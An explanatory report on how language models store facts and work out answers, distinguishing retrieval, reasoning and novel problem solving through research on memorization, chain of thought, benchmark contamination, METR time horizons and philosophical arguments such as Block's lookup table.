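# What Makes AI Systems Useful: Stored Knowledge, Reasoning, Novel Problem Solving and Speed

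## How AI systems store knowledge and work out answers

An AI system can be useful because it stores a lot of knowledge, works out answers it hasn't stored, solves problems nobody has solved, or does any of these quickly. Nearly all of these systems, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are built on a large language model. How useful each ability is depends a good deal on how the model stores facts and works out answers.

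### Training and weights

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A chatbot writes every answer by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text, until the answer ends.

The model turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. It multiplies by numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. Developers then feed the model an enormous body of text. At each point they compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far), which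 is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability nears 0. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Each run took about 40,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $100,000. Those models are small by current standards, since the largest open ones have trillions of weights.

If the training text mentions many times, in different wordings, that the Hungarian physicist Ányos Jedlik was born in January 1800, each mention adjusts the model's weights to make "1800" a more likely continuation of text about his birth, without anyone entering the fact directly. Models learn procedures the same way. Across millions of sums, a model predicts the token after "37 + 58 =" better if its weights carry out something like addition than if they store each sum separately. A model's parametric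 knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up.

Each fact depends on many weights, though, and the same weights contribute to many other facts, so the weights don't resemble a list of records. Unlike adding a record to a list, including a fact in the training text evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can produce it on request. For controlled experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (an earlier part of the same series), Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving each one a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked the models about the other half. When the training text had only one version of each biography, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five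 versions, differently worded and with the sentences shuffled, they answered more than 96% correctly.

Even when models had learned facts well, they could recall them only in certain directions. Some could give a person's full birth date but failed when asked for the year alone. When given every detail of a biography and asked for the person's name, models of every size tested scored close to zero unless the training text had put the details before the name. A database with the same content could look up the name from the details as well as the details from the name. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same asymmetry in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which could supply the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. The exact percentages are three years old and are a poor guide to current products. But Allen-Zhu and Li trace the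 effect to training on text from left to right, which is still the normal way to train a language model.

### One question, answered three ways

Who was born first, Ányos Jedlik or Moritz von Jacobi? Both men built early electric motors, and neither is a household name. (Jedlik was, on 11 January 1800; Jacobi followed on 21 September 1801.)

To compare two people's birth dates and answer immediately, a model must recall both dates and compare them in a single pass through its layers, without writing either one down. Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on such comparisons, using about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies. It chose correctly 71.1% of the time for celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet it could state the birth dates themselves 99% of the time.

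Much larger models still have this weakness when they cannot write out intermediate steps. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. It used questions that chain facts together, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and kept only those where the model had answered each component question correctly when asked separately. Three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered between 37% and 64% of the two-fact questions correctly, and at most 12% once four facts were involved. When the prompt stated the facts instead, using invented names so that the models could not rely on memory, all three answered every two-fact question correctly. A possible explanation, based on research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that the model often retrieves the intermediate fact (here,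 the director's name) but its later layers do not use it.

When asked whether Jedlik or Jacobi was born first, a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. It writes that Jedlik was born on 11 January 1800, then that Jacobi was born on 21 September 1801, then that Jedlik was born first. These steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, help because every token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads when producing the next one. Once both dates are in the text, the model only has to make an easy comparison. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect by training small models to say which of two people had studied the higher-ranked subject, using an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. After training on 50,000 people, a model that answered directly was right 53.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When it stated the two subjects first, it was right 99.6%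 of the time.

Writing out the steps cannot correct a wrong date. In another of these experiments, where the model had to say whether a person's birth month was even or odd, it wrote down the correct month 91.0% of the time. If a wrong month leaves the answer to chance, overall accuracy should be 0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5, or 95.5%. Measured accuracy was 94.2%, so recall failures account for a little over three quarters of the errors.

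For someone more obscure than Jedlik, the weights may hold no reliable dates, and a model can write out a chain of steps from two dates it has made up. A model with access to search can avoid this. It writes a query, the software around it runs the search and adds the resulting passages to the text, and the model reads the dates from them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the term "harness" for this software, which builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the loop going without human input. The answer then depends on the search results, so a page about a namesake, or one with a misprinted year, will produce a wrong answer that cites a source.

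Models also have to learn to read facts from a prompt and combine them. Allen-Zhu gave 8-billion-weight models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them fill in Bob's year without intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. These were base models, trained only to predict text, which probably explains much of the gap between them and the perfect two-fact scores that Detkov and colleagues report for far larger, finished systems. Even those systems had trouble chaining six facts that were all in the prompt: Kimi scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance. So a model that searches usually still needs to write out steps, and current assistants commonly do both.

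### Attempts, checkers and practice

Because the software chooses each token partly at random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. Developers can therefore run many attempts in parallel and keep the most common answer, or one that passes some check. This would help little with the question about Jedlik and Jacobi, because a wrong date in the weights tends to cause the same error in most attempts. It helps when one correct answer among many attempts is enough and there is a way to identify it, though the size of the benefit varies widely with the task.

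A model can also use tools. It can write a short program, have the harness run it, and continue from the output, which is a far more reliable way to multiply two long numbers than predicting the digits. Some tools can serve as a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. A test suite can verify software, but less reliably, because a faulty program can pass if no test runs the faulty code. In the natural sciences, the verifier is often an experiment, which may take months.

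Verifiers also changed how developers train models. Predicting text teaches a model to continue text as its sources would. Reinforcement learning adds practice on problems with checkable answers. Developers collect many written attempts at each problem, use a verifier to mark them, and adjust the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable. After many rounds, models began to write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, check it, abandon it and start another. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example, and such systems are now called reasoning models. The method works best where answers are easy to check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have shared in it. Allen-Zhu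 argues that training after the text-prediction stage tends to sharpen skills a model already has and seldom supplies missing ones.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model worked it out, because the training data may have included the test question or its answer, a problem called contamination. If a web page says that Jacobi was the younger of the two motor builders, a model may name Jedlik correctly without comparing any dates. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a question from a published test about whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4 could answer some questions like this, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had reasoned out the answers or seen the questions in training. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, and Detkov and colleagues renamed everyone in their prompts.

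### Where abilities stand in December 2026

The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

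In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new test set includes tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks in METR's earlier data take people. This changed the horizon's doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the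 horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes required a much smaller gain in ability than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A time horizon expresses task difficulty as the time a person would need, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. Models don't reliably complete every task shorter than their time horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, working on self-contained problems with clear success criteria.

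Models have done less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Even so, the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

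Some AI systems hold far more facts than any person and finish many programming tasks much faster than a professional, but they still fall short at the ordinary work of a research organisation. What does each ability contribute without the others? Is vast knowledge valuable in a system that invents nothing? Are the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2025 and 2026 more than recombinations of what was already known? How far can greater speed make up for lesser ability?

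## What separates retrieval, reasoning and novel problem solving

A child who has memorised the multiplication tables and a child who adds up twelve twelves will both write 144. Measuring how useful each ability is requires knowing which one produced an answer, and the answer alone rarely shows this.

Retrieval is producing an answer already stored in a system's weights or in an outside source, with little further computation. Reasoning is deriving an answer that isn't stored in either place, through steps that depend on one another and on the details of the question. Novel problem solving is solving a problem when neither the answer nor a known method for finding it was available to the solver. The child with the tables retrieved 144, and the child with the additions reasoned to it. Neither solved a novel problem, because both already knew a method.

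*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) splits what this report calls retrieval into memorization and comprehension. Memorization means reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly as it appeared in the training data, and it usually fails if the wording of the question changes much. Comprehension means recalling factual associations even when the question is paraphrased, which is much less than the word usually implies. One of the paper's examples is a test question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A model can pick "populated areas" without working anything out, because the phrase is so closely associated with people.

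Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a search. The solver starts from the question x, moves through intermediate states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and stops at the first state sₖ that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. It chooses each step based on the state it has just reached, and it can't tell in advance how many steps it will need. Looking for lost keys works this way, but following a recipe mostly doesn't. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can perform a set series of operations but struggles with a search of unknown length. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised model allowed t steps of writing can simulate any computation that takes t steps.

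The earlier question about the birth year of the director of *Jaws* takes two lookups, from the film to Steven Spielberg and from Spielberg to 1946. The number and order of lookups would be the same for any film, so by the stricter definition this is hardly a search. By the broader definition it is reasoning, because the second lookup needs the name found in the first. The broader definition is more useful for asking what reasoning adds to knowledge. Detkov and colleagues showed that joining facts is a separate ability from holding them, even when the chain is short and fixed. But if a model has read a page that gives Spielberg's birth year in a sentence about *Jaws*, it can hold the joined fact and answer the same question by retrieval alone.

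### Facts that no reasoning can supply

A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that nobody can infer it from other facts or from general patterns. A system must have it stored, look it up or guess. Identifying one of 365 equally likely days takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information, which reasoning cannot supply. The fact that 4,837 is 7 × 691 is derivable, because anyone who can divide can work it out.

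Many facts fall between those that must be recalled and those that can be worked out. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. They point out that a reader who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" typically couldn't derive it from the question. But the name is descriptive, and a careful reader might well pick it out of the four options. Similarly, someone who knows that Ányos Jedlik was building electric motors in the late 1820s can estimate his birth date to within a few decades, but can't work out that it was 11 January 1800.

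Whether a fact is arbitrary also depends on what else the solver knows. Jedlik's birthday can be calculated from the date of his death and his exact age on that day. A system could in principle store only some of the facts in each such group and derive the rest when needed, which would save storage but take more time. This wouldn't work for the 100,000 people Allen-Zhu and Li invented, because their birth dates, cities and employers couldn't be derived from anything else in the training text.

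### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by retrieval alone. He used it to criticize the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's version of the test lasts an hour.

A typist can produce only so many strings of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible typed conversations of that length is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, A, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.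 The machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because some programmer thought of every clever thing it types.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He gives the example of a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but only because the grandmasters thought of them. Block also answers the objection that this argument would deny intelligence to every machine, since people design them all. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce replies that nobody had put there, whereas a programmer thought of the lookup table's pun and typed it in.

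Several philosophers have resisted the conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence can be found in its linguistic behaviour, without examining its inner process. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that the table has beliefs and intelligence. On his account, beliefs are whatever directly causes the behaviour we take as evidence of belief, and in a brain that cause is the way outputs depend on inputs. A table with the same dependence would therefore have the same beliefs. One objection is that a table is static while a brain changes as it learns. Pelczar replies that the part of the table in use at any moment depends on everything the machine has received so far.

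The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions where the table came from. If somebody had a working program that simulated a mind, software could automatically turn it into a table of its replies to every possible input, without a team of writers. The table would then be an optimised version of the simulated mind, differing only in when the computing took place, so anyone who credited the original program with intelligence would have little reason to deny it to the table.

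A system's value to its user doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. For one hour, Block's machine would be as useful to talk to as a sensible person. But nobody could predict from its replies what would happen in the sixty-first minute, when a person would carry on and the machine would have nothing left to look up. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses Block's example in the debate about present-day systems. The same worry arises there, because good answers to the questions asked so far may be weak evidence of how well a system will answer new ones.

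### How large the table would have to be

Block's machine is logically possible but not practical to build, and we can show why by counting possible questions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of exactly twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, so we need to estimate how many make sense.

The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text, that printed English carries roughly one bit per character, so a reader who has seen the text so far is on average about as unsure of the next character as of a coin toss. At that rate, twenty fairly short words, or about 100 characters, give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sensible questions. Block quotes the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, which happens to match. Block then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵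 of them have a coherent meaning.

A large language model has on the order of 10¹² weights. If every weight could hold one complete answer, a very generous assumption, the model would cover one question in 10¹⁸. Even on Block's much lower figure, it would cover one in a thousand. A system that gives good answers to questions from anywhere in this range must therefore compute most of them. The argument is weaker for any particular answer, because people ask the same questions over and over, and a modest store of answers to common questions can cover much of what they ask.

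A store doesn't need a separate entry for every wording of a question. There are dozens of ways to ask when Jedlik was born, and one date answers all of them, but a system has to recognize that they are the same question. In McDermott's example of a similar shortcut, the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A programmer can merge these branches by adding a slot that stores the name and a rule that inserts it later. The table becomes enormously smaller because the program now computes part of its reply. McDermott estimates that without such shortcuts, the table would have to cover about 10³⁶⁷ different messages for a single turn of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length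 is far smaller than any particle.

Arithmetic is a good test of reasoning because the numbers are exact. Most adults remember that 12 × 12 = 144, but hardly anyone has memorized that 4,837 × 6,291 = 30,429,567. Very few products of four-digit numbers appear in ordinary training text, so a model that correctly multiplies randomly chosen pairs, without having trained on a list of products, has worked out the answers or had a program do so. A model with 10¹² weights would have room for the products of all 81 million four-digit pairs, so size alone doesn't rule out memorization. With ten-digit numbers, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which is more than any existing model could store.

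Long multiplication also shows how closely retrieval and reasoning are mixed. To multiply two four-digit numbers by hand, a person recalls sixteen products of single digits and adds them up in columns, carrying as needed. The person also recalls the procedure, but has to reason to apply it to these particular digits in the right order, with each carry affecting the next column.

### Language models as approximate retrievers

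No language model is a literal lookup table, but it could be something similar. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) argued that these models do "universal approximate retrieval". A language model mixes pieces of its training text instead of returning a stored record as a database does, which makes it both inventive and unreliable.

Kambhampati argues that learning to predict text gives a model an immense bank of solved problems, but no reason to expect principled reasoning, which often requires a hard search. When a model answers a reasoning question correctly, it may therefore be relying on memory and pattern-finding. He compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but anyone who answers it well now has probably read the answer in a book of interview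 questions.

His group tested the two explanations by renaming the objects and actions in planning problems about stacking blocks, without changing the logic. GPT-4 had solved about 30% of the original problems, but its score fell sharply on the renamed versions, which ordinary planning software solved easily.

Later models have done much better on this kind of test. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) report that an early version of OpenAI's o1 solved 52.8% of the disguised block problems, on which no earlier model had reached 5%, and they call o1 an "approximate reasoner". In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created planning tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner, and remained competitive when the names carried no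 meaning. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a smaller Google model, Gemini-3-flash, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems, including the disguised blocks. As a claim about what language models can't do, the thesis was fairly accurate for the models of 2023 but isn't for current ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. For Kambhampati, a shortcut that usually gives the right answer isn't reasoning unless the solver can also establish that the answer is correct. The early o1 didn't meet that standard. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it block problems with no solution, it recognised 27% of them as impossible and produced a complete, and necessarily wrong, plan for 54%. But much human thinking would also fail this standard. It would be odd to say that someone who makes a slip in long multiplication was merely remembering rather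 than reasoning badly.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies differently, by challenging the idea of approximate retrieval itself. A plain lookup table can't go beyond its entries, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Approximate retrieval is supposed to avoid this limit by matching new inputs to similar old ones. Yetman imagines an English-French translator that sorts words by their pairs of letters. The word "kitty" isn't among its stored words, but it shares most of its pairs with "kitten", so the translator answers *chaton*. The translation is correct, but to produce it the system had to represent features of the input, compare them with stored features and compute a match, which is already more than looking up an entry.

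Yetman also cites an experiment in which a small model was trained on move lists from the board game Othello, with a quarter of the possible games left out. The model still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full set. If "retrieval" included this, the term would exclude very little. Still, the translator shows how shallow the computation can be, since matching letter pairs would lead it to a wrong answer on "kit". Kambhampati is also right that an answer produced by resemblance can look just like one that somebody worked out.

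Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to score the intermediate steps that models write out as well as the final answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating these steps as a record of thinking, since they may resemble human working without showing how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that the steps can mislead. They propose altering a step to see whether the answer changes accordingly, which would at least show whether the model was using it.

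### Skill and what it took to acquire it

Retrieval and reasoning are ways of producing an answer. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, examines how a system acquired the ability to produce it. People who play chess well are generally assumed to be intelligent, which is reasonable because they must have learned the game with abilities that would serve for other things too. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers may have built the skill in by hand or supplied it through millions of practice games. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill at a task with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data, which hides how well the system copes with anything it wasn't prepared for.

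Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and accounts for how much the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the tasks differ from what it practised on (the generalization difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Block's machine would score zero because it never acquires a skill. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure this kind of ability.

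Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning doesn't match the distinction between retrieval and reasoning. A pocket calculator computes products that it doesn't store, but it has no intelligence by his definition because it learns nothing. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence is efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. This seems right, since someone who can reason through a difficult legal case is no less intelligent for having taken thirty years to learn how.

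Chollet acknowledges that performance on a task is the right measure when that task, as specified, is all the system is for. A company that needs invoices sorted has no reason to care how much training data the sorting took. The weakness of skill gained from large amounts of training data appears when the invoices change, or when somebody wants the same system to do another job.

### New to the solver and new to the world

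A solution to a problem can be new in several ways. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image or a scientific analogy. Exploratory creativity means finding something that existing rules allow but nobody has yet reached, such as a new theorem from accepted axioms. Transformational creativity means changing the rules. Boden's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as chains. His proposal allowed a class of structures that the earlier view had excluded.

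Boden's kinds of idea don't line up neatly with degrees of difficulty. A trivial pun is combinational, while exploring the consequences of a few axioms can occupy mathematicians for centuries. Under her scheme, a solution can be new even if all its parts were familiar, though the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 have made it pressing to decide how much credit a combination deserves.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who thinks of them from ideas that are new in human history. The physicist Allan Cormack's work shows why both matter. In the early 1960s he worked out how to reconstruct a cross-section of the body from X-ray measurements taken along many lines through it, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. He didn't know at the time that the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon had solved the underlying mathematical problem in 1917. By the definition given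 at the start, Cormack solved a novel problem, although he added nothing new to mathematics on that point. Radon's earlier solution doesn't make Cormack's achievement any weaker as evidence of his ability.

Suppose Cormack had read Radon. He would still have had to notice that his question about X-rays and tissue was Radon's question about recovering a function from its totals along lines. After that, he would only have had to apply a known method. Whether this counts as novel problem solving depends on where we say the problem begins. A competent student could look up the solution to the mathematical version, but someone who starts with a patient and an X-ray tube has no method for choosing which branch of mathematics to consult, and finding the connection may take most of the effort. So a method counts as available only if the solver has some way of telling that it applies.

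Rediscovery is much harder to establish for a language model than for Cormack, because the model's training text probably included the result. The model might still fail to recall a theorem stored in its weights, just as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recall some facts from one direction only. If it then proves the theorem step by step, it has reasoned to it, but an outside observer would struggle to rule out that partial recall of the published proof guided the steps.

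### How far the category depends on the solver

These cases suggest that whether a problem calls for retrieval, reasoning or novel problem solving depends on the solver as well as the problem. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with contamination. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it may complete the next by pattern. A benchmark can therefore go from measuring reasoning to measuring memory even if its questions don't change.

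But even a very large store can't turn every problem into retrieval, as the table-size calculation shows. A model could have stored the product of any particular pair of ten-digit numbers, but the products of all such pairs exceed the capacity of every existing model. A model that reliably multiplies ten-digit numbers must therefore compute the answers, regardless of who built it or what data it was trained on. Conversely, no solver can derive a stranger's birthday from unrelated facts, however good its reasoning. If nobody has solved a problem, no store contains the solution, though stored knowledge can still supply useful methods.

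A separate argument is that the three abilities lie on a single continuum. Someone may recall that 12 × 12 is 144, get 13 × 12 by adding another twelve, multiply two four-digit numbers by the method taught in school, and, with enough talent, devise a faster method of multiplication. Each task requires somewhat more than the one before, and it is hard to say where remembering becomes working out. Yetman's translator, which partly looks things up and partly computes, would be somewhere near 13 × 12.

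Stored answers and methods behave differently as problems grow. A table for multiplying n-digit numbers needs about a hundred times as many entries for each extra digit, though looking up any one entry stays quick. The instructions for long multiplication fit on a page however long the numbers are, but the work grows roughly with the square of n, from 16 single-digit products for four-digit numbers to 100 for ten-digit numbers. A system can combine stored answers and methods in any proportion, so a particular answer may not fall clearly into either category. The difference is still large enough to measure by giving the system longer problems and checking whether it stays accurate and how much more computation it needs.

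The line between reasoning and novel problem solving is less sharp, because there is no comparable difference in how they grow. Both can involve a search of unpredictable length. Someone looking for a better way to multiply can't tell how long the search will last or whether a better way exists, while someone who knows the school method can tell in advance how many small products it will take. But plenty of ordinary reasoning is also unpredictable, including the search that Nwadike and colleagues describe, and a solver looking for a new method still works by trying steps and checking where they lead. A problem is novel when the solver's knowledge gives too little guidance about which steps to try, and that is a matter of degree.

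## How to tell whether an answer was recalled or worked out

To find out whether a system recalled an answer or worked it out, researchers change the question and check whether the score changes, set tasks the system can't have seen before, or examine the model's internal activity. Each method relies on assumptions, and if one is false, the result can mean something quite different.

### Changing the question

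Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions in a published test. Researchers then rewrite every question with different names and numbers, without changing its difficulty, and the model correctly answers 60% of the new versions. Since the new versions appear nowhere in the training data, the 60% measures how often the model can work out an answer, and the other 20 percentage points on the original test must come from recall.

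The model recalled more than 20% of the originals, though, because it could have worked out some of the recalled answers anyway. Let r be the share of the originals that it recalls, and w its chance of working out an answer that it doesn't recall. If recall never misleads, the model scores r + (1 − r)w on the originals and w on the new versions. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6,

r = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

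So out of 100 original questions, the model recalled 50 and worked out 30 of the other 50.

This calculation assumes that the model is as likely to recall the answers to easy questions as to hard ones. The model would get the same two scores if it recalled only the 20 answers that it couldn't work out, or if it recalled all 80 of the answers it got right, including 60 that it could have worked out. From the scores alone, the recalled share could therefore be anywhere between 20% and 80%.

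The new versions may also be harder than the originals. If the model could have worked out 70% of the originals without help from memory, the recalled share falls from a half to a third. If it could have worked out 80%, it needn't have recalled any, and the difference in difficulty accounts for the whole gap.

A model may also mistake a rewritten question for the original and give the old answer, which is now wrong. Suppose it recalls the answers to 30% of the original questions and can work out 71% of any questions it doesn't answer from memory. If it gives the old answer to slightly more than half of the rewritten versions of the questions it remembers, it again scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the rewritten questions. The formula gives a recalled share of 50%, when the true figure is 30%.

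The best-known early test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular test, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models at the time usually did somewhat worse on the new versions, and far worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problem. Two studies from 2026 apply the same idea to harder material and newer models.

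*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used software tests, which run part of a program and check that the result equals a stated value. The researchers took tests from 14 Python projects, hid the stated values and asked seven models to predict them, with the relevant files in the prompt. They then used a software tool to change the inputs, run the programs again and record the new results. All seven models did worse on the changed tests. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69.1% to 65.0%, and GPT-4.1-Mini from 66.6% to 58.8%. By the formula, DeepSeek-R1 had recalled about 12% of the original values and GPT-4.1-Mini about 19%.

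Wang and colleagues attribute the drop of four to eight points to memorization. But their tool was meant to design "a more complex test case", with edge cases and different types of data, so the new questions were probably harder, which could explain most of the drop. The scores on the changed tests are better evidence of whether the models recalled their answers or worked them out. Even the weakest model correctly predicted 42% of results that it is very unlikely to have seen.

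Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Written rules kept events in the right order and made totals add up. The models always had the article in the prompt. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the article, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictional versions.

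Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 95.67% to 92.30%. The formula still gives a recalled share of 44%, because it divides this small gap by a failure rate that is also small. A difference in difficulty of just over three points would reduce that share to zero, so the calculation is of little use for models that are nearly always right.

Several other results suggest that models weren't simply repeating remembered answers. When they failed a reasoning question about a fictional article, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the real-world fact. This is limited evidence, since an article about an invented space programme contains little that would prompt a model to recall Apollo. All nine models also did worse on the fictional articles, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, when they only had to find an answer stated in the text, although the drop was statistically significant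 for only six. This is stronger evidence, because finding a stated answer takes very little reasoning, so unfamiliar names may just make a text harder for a model to read.

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until they had replaced about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. We'd expect this if the remaining familiar names lead the model to recall facts that contradict the page. Extra reasoning didn't remove the gap for one OpenAI model, which was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

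### Familiar questions with a different answer

In a well-known riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish, yet each takes one home. The answer is that they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the catch to four fish, which leaves nothing to explain. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and put each question to nine models ten times. The altered riddles reveal when a model is relying on memory, because the remembered answer is usually wrong.

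The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the look-alikes. In 90.8% of their errors on the look-alikes, they answered as if there were a trick when there was none. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly switched to the literal reading for the look-alikes, but each of the other eight models treated more than a third of them as trick questions.

To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. If a model had memorized a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, and its odds of answering the look-alike correctly were 24% lower. The formula gives a recalled share of 69%, but this would be an overestimate because the formula assumes that recall never misleads, and here it clearly does.

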